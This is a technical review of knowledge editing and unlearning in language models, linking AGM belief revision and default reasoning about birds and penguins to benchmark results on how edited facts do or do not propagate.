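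Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. It requires that an agent who gives up a belief and later accepts it again also regain all the other beliefs that were lost with it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. When a reliable source later tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, although her only evidence for them was the novel. Recovery would also be undesirable in unlearning, because teaching the model one general fact about a removed topic could bring back the details.

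Recovery is meant to prevent needless losses, and it has proved hard to replace. *Syntax-Preserving Belief Change Operators for Logic Programs* (2017) describes several possible replacements, including a relevance postulate under which an agent may drop a sentence only if it helps to imply the one she is giving up. An operation called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery but removes far too many beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she could not give up without also losing the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finding a plausible contraction without Recovery is still an open problem for logically closed sets of beliefs.

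### Removing an exception can create a belief

Unlike withdrawing "birds fly", withdrawing "penguins do not fly" leads the reasoner to conclude the opposite of the withdrawn statement. Penguins are still birds, birds still fly, and nothing now blocks the inference that penguins fly. Inheritance networks, default logic and rational closure all give this result.

This conflicts with Inclusion, which allows no new beliefs after a contraction. AGM can require this because classical logic is monotonic, but in default reasoning, removing a statement can add conclusions. One way to keep Inclusion is to apply it only to the stored statements, which do shrink. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) finds that AGM's two postulates about contracting conjunctions also fail in a logic of rules with exceptions. Recovery can still hold if the system keeps a record of the contraction and can undo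 it.

The result also depends on where the exception appears. Suppose the general rule is "birds fly unless they are penguins", and "penguins do not fly" is a separate statement. Withdrawing the separate statement then leaves open whether penguins fly, because the general rule still doesn't apply to them. A developer who wants to leave that question open in a model therefore has to block the default for penguins as well as remove the exception.

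This matters more when the exception is a warning than when it is about penguins. Suppose a model has learned that the berries in a region are edible, except for one poisonous kind. Unlearning the exception could leave it recommending the poisonous berries, even though a quiz on the deleted fact would show a successful removal.

### Stored and derived properties

The table assumes that the reasoner stores "birds fly" once and works out the rest. In 1969 the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that human memory is organized this way, building on a computer model of Quillian's. Langston, in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, calls the principle cognitive economy, meaning that memory stores each property with the highest concept it applies to, so "breathes" is stored with "animal" and not with every kind of animal. If people derive properties by following links, they should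 take longer when there are more links. Collins and Quillian timed people judging simple sentences such as "a robin is a bird", and answers were slower when there were more links. But Langston cautions that the principle came from a computer with limited memory, and that the brain may not have that limitation.

A language model has no obvious need to save storage space either. Its training text probably includes many sentences about sparrows flying, so it may store "sparrows fly" directly and also be able to derive it from "birds fly".

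Two models that answer every question about the network identically can respond differently to the same edit. Suppose one derives that sparrows fly, while the other also has a stored copy of that fact. If a developer successfully changes the general rule to "birds do not fly", the first model derives that sparrows do not fly. In the second, sparrows still fly, because the stored fact is about a narrower concept than the new rule and so overrides it by specificity. The stored fact was redundant before the edit, but now it looks like an exception to the general rule, just as the statement about penguins did before.

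Someone who sees only the edited model therefore can't tell whether sparrows are a true exception or a leftover copy of the old rule. Comparing answers from before and after the edit helps a little, since sparrows used to agree with the general rule and penguins did not. But that agreement doesn't show that the belief about sparrows depended on the rule, because it might have had its own evidence. Asking about an invented species, described only as a kind of bird, would at least show whether the general rule had changed, because the model cannot have a stored answer for it.

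Logicians met the same problem in AGM, which treats a derived belief the same as any other member of $K$. Later theories use a belief base, which contains only the beliefs an agent holds independently, and discard derived beliefs that no longer follow from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the belief about Ms. Smith independently, while Bob derives it from his basic belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote in favour and Bob expects her not to.

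Whether the stored copy about sparrows should survive depends on what the developer means by "birds do not fly", and typing that sentence into an editing tool does not specify the meaning. If it is a default rule, the copy can survive, since defaults allow exceptions. If it means that no bird flies at all, then the new rule, "sparrows are birds" and "sparrows fly" cannot all be true, and at least one must be given up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. General laws usually rank above single facts, which would favour dropping "sparrows fly".

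### Moving and deleting a concept

Moving penguins from birds to fish means removing the link to birds and adding one to fish. AGM revision removes beliefs only to avoid a contradiction, and nothing in the network rules out being both a bird and a fish, so adding "penguins are fish" would not remove the old link. Penguins would then have two parents, inheriting wings from birds and gills from fish. An edit such as "a cobra is a kind of dog" therefore relies on an unstated belief that nothing is both a dog and a snake.

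Once the old link to "bird" is removed, an inheritance network or a belief base no longer implies that penguins have wings, since the only support for that came through "bird". A contraction on AGM's logically closed set could keep "penguins have wings", because the statement is already in the set and nothing about fish contradicts it. "Penguins do not fly" stays in every version because it was stored directly with penguins, although it may no longer be an exception to anything.

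Deleting "bird" is the least well defined of the six edits. AGM removes sentences, not concepts, so the developer has to decide which sentences go. If every link to and from "bird" is removed, sparrows are no longer connected to "animal", and the reasoner cannot infer that they breathe. To avoid this, the developer could attach sparrows and penguins directly to "animal" before the deletion. The developer could also copy "fly" and "have wings" down to sparrows first, so that the reasoner would lose the category but almost none of its content. A developer might reasonably want any of these results when asking a model to forget birds.

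AGM does not settle such choices. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the theory requires a ranking of beliefs but gives limited guidance on where to get one. The survey also notes that AGM's operations are computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems usually have to approximate them. This is a problem for a model's general knowledge, though not for a set as small as six statements about birds.

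### Comparing edited models with a Bayesian reasoner

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that knowledge editing is a form of belief revision and has inherited its unsolved problems. They list 12, or 13 in the journal version. Some concern what counts as a correct edit. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no agreed way to choose. Statements of the form "it is not the case that X" often leave several possibilities open in the same way, which is why withdrawing a rule is harder to specify than replacing it. The correct edit also depends on what else the model believes, which testers rarely check.

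Other problems concern the tests. A model that learns that a new species is a vertebrate should adjust its estimate of whether the species is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how far. Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that anyone can edit. A model might be imitating the many people who wrote its training text, so it would be unclear whose belief the edit changes. And training a model to predict the next token does not obviously teach it how to revise its beliefs, so there is little reason to expect a few more training steps on one sentence to produce a rational revision.

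Their experiment gets around some of these problems by building a world in which the right answer is known. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated sentences in which some facts made others more likely. A person's place of education affected their probable occupation, for example, and their place of birth affected their probable citizenship. They trained a model with 83 million parameters on these sentences, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model estimates an occupation by averaging over the schools a person may have attended:

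$$p(\text{job} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

An edit to the school counts as a large number of new observations, which raises the probability of the new school. The formula then gives the new probabilities for each job. The language model received the same edit through LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. Across 5,000 test cases, the researchers measured how often the language model's top answer matched the Bayesian model's.

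| Fact tested | All edits: before | All edits: after | Edits that should change the dependent fact: before | Edits that should change the dependent fact: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact (school) | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact (job) | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about someone else | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

The edits always took hold and barely affected answers about other people. But when a person's new school should have changed their most likely job, the model gave the right job only 1% of the time, down from 97%. Accuracy fell because the correct answer had changed and the model's answer had not, rather than because the model had forgotten people's jobs. This is almost entirely under-spreading, which the usual reliability and locality scores would not have shown. In one case, changing a writer's school should have made "politician" her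 most likely occupation instead of "Hollywood producer", but the model did not make the inference. It also failed to accept the edited sentence when it ended in "is true".

The result covers one small model and one editing method, and the model had not properly learned words like "not" and "or" even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They also had to choose which Bayesian reasoner to imitate, and another might share evidence between similar schools. Even so, the test relied on links between facts that the model had seen throughout training.

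### Should developers edit facts at all?

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that developers should not rely on editing to keep models accurate. Language models learn to produce plausible text, which includes common mistakes, and can give contradictory answers to the same prompt. Treating them as stores of fact encourages people to trust them for something they were not built to do. Part of this argument rests on experiments with models from 2019 to 2023 and is now dated, but the objection that there are too many facts to edit still holds. Wikidata listed more than 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts change every day. Developers would have to choose which facts to edit, and their choices would introduce bias. Obscure facts are at particular risk because they are easier to change by accident and testers are less likely to check them.

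Pinter and Elhadad add that consistent updating is NP-hard in some older systems for tracking the reasons behind beliefs. They conclude that editing will at best handle ripple effects approximately. This worst-case result does not rule out good performance on a modest hierarchy, and some theories of inheritance have efficient algorithms. But the editing methods in use don't compute a consistent update at all.

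Pinter and Elhadad would prefer models that look facts up in an external source, where an edit is an ordinary database update and the model can cite the source. They concede that this approach has its own problems. GPT-3 often gave outdated answers from its weights even when it had received the current facts. Looking facts up also doesn't remove knowledge that a model already has, as unlearning is meant to do. They accept editing as a tool for studying how models work and how robust they are.

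Hase and colleagues share many of these doubts but regard editing as necessary, both to keep models current and to give people control over individual beliefs, including those that affect safety. Propagation also bears on the objection that there are too many facts to edit one by one. If a change to "bird" reached every kind of bird, one edit could replace thousands; otherwise, developers would have to edit each kind separately.

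Later results support both sides. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic testing, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports, and that methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row. On the other hand, *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied a method that trains a model on many synthetic documents about a false fact instead of on a single sentence. The method instilled the belief more strongly when the documents stated the fact directly and were consistent with one another about the imagined world. How realistic they looked mattered much less. These documents can state an edit's consequences, which the model would have to infer if it were given only "birds do not fly".

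## Do language models reason with general rules and exceptions before any edit?

Editing "birds fly" can change a model's answers about sparrows only if the model derives those answers from what it has learned about birds, instead of storing them separately. Researchers have tested for this dependence by putting rules, exceptions and new facts into a prompt and asking the model what follows. These tests leave the weights unchanged and measure an ability that edits would have to rely on.

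Results from small and older models matter more here than usual because editing requires access to a model's weights, and much of the editing research uses models of modest size. For example, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and Fang and colleagues edited an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3.

### Rules, exceptions and irrelevant facts

Linguists call a statement like "birds fly" a generic, meaning that it generalizes about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most". People go on accepting generics when they know of exceptions. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open-weight chat models, including Llama 2 (13B), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, do the same. In each conversation, the model first agreed to a generic. The researchers then stated one more fact and asked again. The fact was an exception ("penguins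 don't fly"), a supporting case ("owls fly") or something unrelated ("lions have manes"), and none of these should change the answer. Some generics were everyday statements, and others were abstract, such as "birds have property P".

Every model agreed with generics less often after seeing an exception, and four of the seven then rejected the abstract generics every time. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as consistent with human nonmonotonic reasoning. But they also write that people keep believing "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, while a classical reasoner would give up that belief. By that standard, the models made a mistake by rejecting the rule instead of limiting it. One counterexample might be a fair reason to doubt a claim about an unknown property P, but the models also agreed less often with everyday generics.

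Unrelated facts also lowered agreement, which is harder to justify. Agreement fell below 50% for four models on everyday generics and below 20% for five models on abstract ones. Even supporting cases lowered agreement, to under 10% for Mixtral on the abstract set. Agreement also fell when the researchers stated the fact and asked only once, so repeating the question, which may hint that the first answer was wrong, does not fully explain the drop. Telling the models to think step by step did not solve the problem. Only OpenHermes 2.5, a version of Mistral with extra training on code, stayed above 85% on both sets when the added fact was unrelated.

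Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models what follows from a generic instead of whether the generic is true, and the best models did much better. They tested 28 models on 20 patterns from the literature on default reasoning. Each pattern had 20 everyday examples and 20 with invented kinds such as "zarpies", which prevented the models from relying on familiar facts. The models were asked whether they could "defeasibly" infer a conclusion, meaning that later information might overturn it, and answered yes or no.

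| Pattern | Premises | Proposed conclusion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple default | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies | Yes |
| Subconcept inherits | Sparrows are birds. Birds fly. | Sparrows fly | Yes |
| Specificity | Birds fly. Penguins don't. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly | Yes |
| Independent properties | Dogs are hairy. Dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy | Yes |
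| Someone else is an exception | Dogs have tails. David and Chuck are dogs. Chuck has no tail. | David has a tail | Yes |
| Nixon diamond | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans aren't. Nixon is both. | Nixon is a pacifist | No |

The answer for Fido takes a side on the drowning problem, since it agrees with inheritance networks and not with rational closure.

On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, GPT-4 93.5% and the much smaller Gemma 2 (9B) 92.7%. Seven models scored close to 50%, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken treat as chance. But the right answer is "yes" in 12 of the 15 patterns, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. Phi-2 (80.1%), Llama 2 13B (79.9%) and Llama 2 70B (78.1%) scored about that, so their results are weak evidence of any reasoning.

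Exceptions also lowered accuracy on everyday examples. Averaged over all 28 models, accuracy fell from 80.5% for the simple default to 59.2% when another individual was an exception. For example, the models were less likely to conclude that David has a tail when Chuck lacked one.

The style of the prompt made a large difference. Adding a few solved examples helped many of the weaker models but lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 6.8 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 points among models that had scored above 75% without it, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked whether a hummingbird called Henry drinks nectar, given that another hummingbird, Frank, doesn't. Its response said that Henry probably does, but gave the final answer "no" because the inference could turn out to be false. This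 was a mistake because every default conclusion could turn out to be false.

Models may also read generics as universal statements. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" do not entail that Chuck is cute, since he might be an exception. The 28 models were right on only 25.1% of questions like this, compared with 74.8% when the premise was "all cats are cute" and the conclusion did follow. They answered "yes" about equally often in both cases, so they either ignored the missing "all" or tended to answer "yes" regardless. A model that read an edit to "birds do not fly" as "no bird flies" would wrongly apply it to birds that should remain exceptions.

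Some models distinguish generics from universal statements. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated with models an experiment in which children and adults had learned of a new property and judged whether a particular bear had it. Of ten vision-language models, only the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL reliably recognized the animals and understood "all" and "some". Like people, both were most likely to extend the property to the bear after "all bears", less likely after "bears" and least likely after "some bears". In the middle layers of the 8B model, the internal states for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears" and separate from those for plain generics, so the model was not just matching words. Language models therefore do not inevitably read generics as universals, though this experiment included no exceptions.

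### Newer models and changing evidence

More recent models handle fixed hierarchies fairly well but have trouble when the facts change. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models facts about invented categories one at a time and asked after each fact whether a conclusion still held. If a new fact blocked a property at one point in a tree of categories, the model had to withdraw the property from everything below that point and leave the neighbouring branches alone, as it would have to after an edit. The answer key follows the skeptical theory of inheritance (Horty, Thomason and Touretzky, 1990).

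GPT-5.1 answered at least 93% of the easy inheritance questions correctly, but only 70% to 80% of the hard ones, which involved larger hierarchies. It did worse on chains of default rules, scoring 64.3% on the easy set and 55.1% on the hard one. Many of its errors came from failing to revise conclusions it had already accepted. When a new fact defeated such a conclusion in the default-rule tasks, GPT-5.1 changed its answer correctly only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognized in 95.4% of these cases that the new fact weakened the conclusion, but changed its answer in only 20.3%. When Park and colleagues withdrew a premise, the models they tested made the opposite error and often dropped conclusions that still held.

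Letting a model reason at length can help. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on default-rule updates that supported its current answer than on those that defeated it. With thinking on, the difference was about one point. By contrast, step-by-step prompts did harm in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's 2025 study. The results may differ because Qwen3 was trained to reason at length, while most of the models Kirkpatrick and Sterken prompted were not. This explanation is tentative because Sadhu and colleagues tested only two reasoning setups. If it is right, editing tests that score a short completion prevent the reasoning that would help a model most.

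In the same experiment, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 (8B), wrongly changed its answer 36% of the time when the new fact concerned an unrelated part of the tree. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 (31B) did so less than 1% of the time.

Working out what exceptions have in common is a different skill from applying stated exceptions. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave eleven models a rule of the form "things like this have that property, unless they are abnormal" and several small worlds where some objects broke it. The models had to write one definition of "abnormal" that repaired the rule in every world while marking as few objects as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98.8% of the 600 problems, but only 62.2% of its definitions worked in new worlds generated in the same way. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 85.2% and 24.8%. Its definitions marked the fewest unnecessary exceptions but were by far the longest,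 which suggests that many of them covered the given cases one by one without capturing what they shared.

### Do new members inherit properties?

Tests of inheritance introduce a new member of a familiar category and check whether the model gives it the category's properties. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) ran such a test on 22 models, including GPT-J and several sizes of GPT-2. It compared the probability each model gave a phrase such as "can fly" in two contexts, one where the phrase was true and one where it was false. A model was right if it gave the phrase a higher probability in the true context, so guessing would score 50%.

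| Test | True version | False version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar animal | A robin can fly. | A penguin can fly. | 67.1% |
| New member | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9% |
| Distracting sentence first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 59.2% |
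| Distracting sentence in between | The same three sentences, with the one about the penguin second | The same, ending "a dax can fly" | 47.2% |

The second row may not show successful inheritance, because a model could get these items right by associating "robin" with "fly" wherever the two words appear. The distracting sentence removes that shortcut, because both versions now contain the same animals and the model has to track which one is the wug. Accuracy fell to chance when the distraction came just before the question. In the GPT-2 and GPT-J families, which predict text from left to right, larger models did worse on this test. GPT-J was as much as 26.2 points below chance, so it systematically favoured the wrong animal.

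Some of the correct answers did not depend on the relevant knowledge either. When models wrongly ranked "a penguin can fly" above "a robin can fly", or made a similar mistake, they still correctly answered the matching question about a new member 41.3% of the time. Misra and colleagues conclude that these models relied largely on superficial cues.

### Category membership or resemblance?

Even a model that reliably extends properties from birds to robins might do so because robins resemble the typical bird rather than because they are birds. People showed a similar tendency in experiments that the psychologist Steven Sloman published in 1998. They were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

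Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two explanations with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models could not have a stored answer about robins. The researchers asked four models 4,032 such questions: Llama 3 (8B), Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. The second concept belonged to the first in half of the questions. Both members and non-members included similar and dissimilar concepts. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, first from how words are used in text and second from people's judgments about which of three things is the odd one out. By the second measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82).

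Membership mattered most. The models gave the answer that membership required in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the similarity measure. The probability of "yes" also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on human judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 for the one based on text. The average probability of "yes" for members stayed mostly above 50%, even when they were dissimilar. It was higher for similar non-members than for dissimilar ones, but seldom passed 50% for either, except in Llama 3.

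The researchers then looked for the part of the model's internal state that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A". Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

1. Assume that the model makes this judgment internally and that its answer depends on the result.
2. Choose two questions with different results. "Birds, orchids" should lead to "no", for example, and "birds, robins" to "yes".
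3. Run both questions, and record the internal states $h_{\text{orchid}}$ and $h_{\text{robin}}$ at the same layer and word position.
4. Learn a rotation $R$ that lines the judgment up with a few coordinates of the state, and a mask $m$ that selects them.
5. In the orchid run, replace only those coordinates with their values from the robin run:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{orchid}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{robin}}\big]$$

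6. Let the model finish the orchid question from the altered state. If the coordinates carry the judgment, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

The score is the share of pairs in which the answer matches the assumption's prediction. With similarity measured by human judgments, the best location in each model scored between 80% and 85%. In Mistral and the larger Gemma, the most effective locations were around the end of the second concept's name, at about layers 10 to 20. As a check, the researchers trained the same procedure to produce two arbitrary words instead of "yes" and "no". This version always scored lower, so the method could not simply force any result.

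If those coordinates carried only membership, they should work just as well for dissimilar members and similar non-members, but on these harder cases the scores fell to between 63% and 67%. With the text-based measure, the fall was only three to five points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' representations mix membership with resemblance. Part of the fall may simply reflect the models' tendency to make more mistakes on these cases even when nobody alters their states. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies how models acquire such categories in the first place, using training sentences that never name them.

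### What a mix of the two predicts for edits

If edits spread through the same mixture, their effects should depend on similarity as well as category links. Suppose a developer edits a model so that all birds, without exception, have some new property. The similarity scores in the table come from the measure based on human judgments.

| Concept | Similarity to "bird" | Correct result | Predicted result |
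|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle (typical member) | 0.95 | Changes | Changes |
| Penguin (atypical member) | 0.82 | Changes | Changes less reliably |
| Bee (similar non-member) | 0.92 | Stays the same | Sometimes changes |
| Cabinet (dissimilar non-member) | 0.08 | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Because membership had the stronger influence, edits should wrongly change bees less often than they correctly change penguins. A locality test that draws unrelated concepts at random would seldom include anything like a bee, so it could miss these errors. The same reasoning suggests that a model edited to classify cobras as dogs will not readily give them the properties of dogs, because everything else it has learned about cobras still resembles what it has learned about snakes.

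This is a prediction to test on edited models. Here the new fact was in the prompt, where the model could use it while answering. Most editing methods change weights instead and may not engage the same process. The choice of property also matters, because after an edit about flying, an unchanged answer may reflect either an exception or a stored copy of the old fact. Using an invented property avoids both problems.

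## Do the consequences of an edited fact follow?

After an edit to the weights, a model has to recall the new fact unaided and combine it with knowledge the edit did not change. Most tests of this ability use facts about people, places and organizations instead of categories, but the inferences have a similar form. To name the profession of Prince's sister, a model combines who she is with what she does, just as it would combine "cobras are dogs" with "dogs bark" to conclude that cobras bark.

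### Six kinds of consequence

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced the term "ripple effect" into research on editing. They used it for the facts a model needs to add, change or delete to stay consistent with an edit. Later researchers also apply it to unwanted changes. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the table illustrates with an edit that falsely makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of the musician Prince.

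| Criterion | What it tests | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule, such as that siblinghood runs both ways | Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact combined with a fact about its new object | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | A fact that leads to the edited subject, combined with the edit | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
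| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Other correct answers to the edited question | Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling | Stays the same |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the same subject | Prince's mother | Stays the same |

Both kinds of compositionality have counterparts in a concept hierarchy. Editing a model to classify a cobra as a dog, then asking whether a cobra barks, resembles Compositionality I, because the model has to go from the edited fact to an unedited fact about dogs. Changing "birds fly" and asking about sparrows resembles Compositionality II, because the model has to get from sparrows to birds before the edit applies.

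RippleEdits contains 4,000 edits built from Wikidata (the paper's abstract says 5,000). Half add facts that had recently entered the database. The other half insert false facts, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Handwritten rules for 54 relations generate an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so failed edits and gaps in the model's knowledge of the other facts can't explain wrong answers.

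They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more local change. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA (7B) and GPT-NeoX (20B). For comparison, they also put the edit in the prompt without changing the weights, using a sentence that began "Imagine that". The results for LLaMA on popular subjects are typical.

| Criterion | ROME | Edit in the prompt |
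|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Compositionality II | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 20.6% | 78.0% |
| Average | 49.4% | 81.3% |

Across all models and groups of subjects, the three editing methods averaged between 38.8% and 71.4%. The prompt did better than ROME in five of six direct comparisons. The comparison is slightly uneven because each method was tested only on the questions tied to its own successful edits.

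The averages overstate how well ROME spreads the consequences of an edit. A model can pass the aliasing questions by repeating the new object whenever Prince is mentioned under any name. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the answers to propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set appear word for word in the edit, so a model could answer them by copying.

Cohen and colleagues also classified 200 wrong answers from each of several edited models. For LLaMA edited with ROME, only 20.5% were the old answer, 45% were non-answers such as "unknown", and 34.5% were new errors or unrelated to the question. ROME evidently disturbed LLaMA's related knowledge but seldom updated it correctly. In the small model that Hase and colleagues edited, by contrast, dependent facts nearly always kept their old values.

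Popular subjects were harder on one measure, logical generalization. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. If they are right, general concepts such as "bird" should be among the hardest to edit consistently.

These figures come from models that are several years old, but researchers still use the benchmark, and weight edits still do poorly on it. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), the best method for Qwen2.5-7B was retrieval, which looks up the edited fact in an external store and adds it to the prompt. It scored 0.44, compared with 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME, which both edit weights. Putting the fact in the prompt still worked better than editing the weights, but it failed more than half the time.

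The absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took edits from RippleEdits but built its own sets of related facts. When AlphaEdit was applied only to the target fact in GPT-J, 66.8% of the facts that should have changed did. *On Scope Classification* reports a score below 0.23 for AlphaEdit on the same model. Averaged over five editing methods, Huang and colleagues found that 62.5% of the dependent facts changed correctly, but the models lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. By this measure, over-spreading was at least as serious a problem as under-spreading.

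### Chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of inference. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. This is a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer, and MQuAKE also has three-hop and four-hop questions.

In one of its cases, the question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The original chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville. One edit makes James Watt the creator of WALL-E, and another moves the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. To reach the new correct answer, Beijing, the model also has to recall that Watt worked at the University of Glasgow.

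The benchmark has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023. Zhong and colleagues ran their main experiments on 3,000 of the invented cases. They kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall. They wrote three versions of each question and counted a correct answer to any one of them as a success. The table gives their results for GPT-J.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | The same, reasoning step by step |
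|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original facts) | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in nine out of ten chains but correctly answered only 7% of the questions that combined them. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% correctly with the original facts, so its existing difficulty with combining facts explains only part of the failure.

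Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, a method that keeps the edits outside the model. The model splits a question into steps, answers each one, and checks the answer against a list of edits before continuing. MeLLo clearly outperformed the methods that changed weights, but like retrieval, it does not change the model's own knowledge.

*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of MQuAKE's 3,000 answers become wrong if all the edits apply at once, because an edit from one case can alter the chain in another. This doesn't affect the table above, because Zhong and colleagues edited each case separately. They corrected the dataset in September 2024.

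Recent scores can also exaggerate the improvement since 2023. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) points out that most questions in a current version of the benchmark have two hops and end in the edited fact, as did 241 of the 300 test cases for a Qwen model. After plain fine-tuning, models answer such questions correctly 81% to 89% of the time. Accuracy is only about 30% on all three models tested when an unedited fact follows the edited one, so that the model has to continue from its new knowledge.

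The same result holds for CaKE, which *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes as adding specially constructed multi-hop prompts to the edit, so training the model to combine facts was evidently not enough.

This matters for category edits, because "a cobra is a dog" is useful only if the model can then infer that cobras bark. An edit to "birds fly" should be easier to apply to sparrows, since the edited fact comes last in the inference. This advantage may be particular to fine-tuning, however. In RippleEdits, when ROME was used to edit LLaMA, it did better on Compositionality II questions, which end in the edited fact, than on Compositionality I questions, which start from it, for random subjects (49.5% against 35.5%), but worse for popular ones.

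### Why edits miss

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* attributes the 30% figure to the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact. Fine-tuning on "The British Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak" trains the model to answer with his name. But to find Sunak's wife without first writing his name, the model needs an internal representation of him that its later layers can use to look her up. The paper's editing method, LEGIBLE, is designed to store the fact in that form. On the same chains, it scored higher than the unedited model did with its original facts. This suggests that the models could combine the two facts, but fine-tuning had stored one of them in a form they couldn't use.

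Ordinary training has similar gaps. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained on a relation in one direction can fail to learn the reverse, and that models combine facts poorly when they can't write out the steps. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) concludes that the existing facts a model can build on when it learns a new one are those it already represents linearly. This roughly means that one fixed matrix converts the representation of a subject into that of the answer.

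ROME may miss these consequences for a different reason. It attaches the new fact to the internal state at the subject's name, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince". The edit can then help only if the model identifies Prince internally before the layer that ROME changed. The same problem could affect an edit about birds, since a question about whether sparrows fly doesn't contain the word "bird".

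#### Similar gradients

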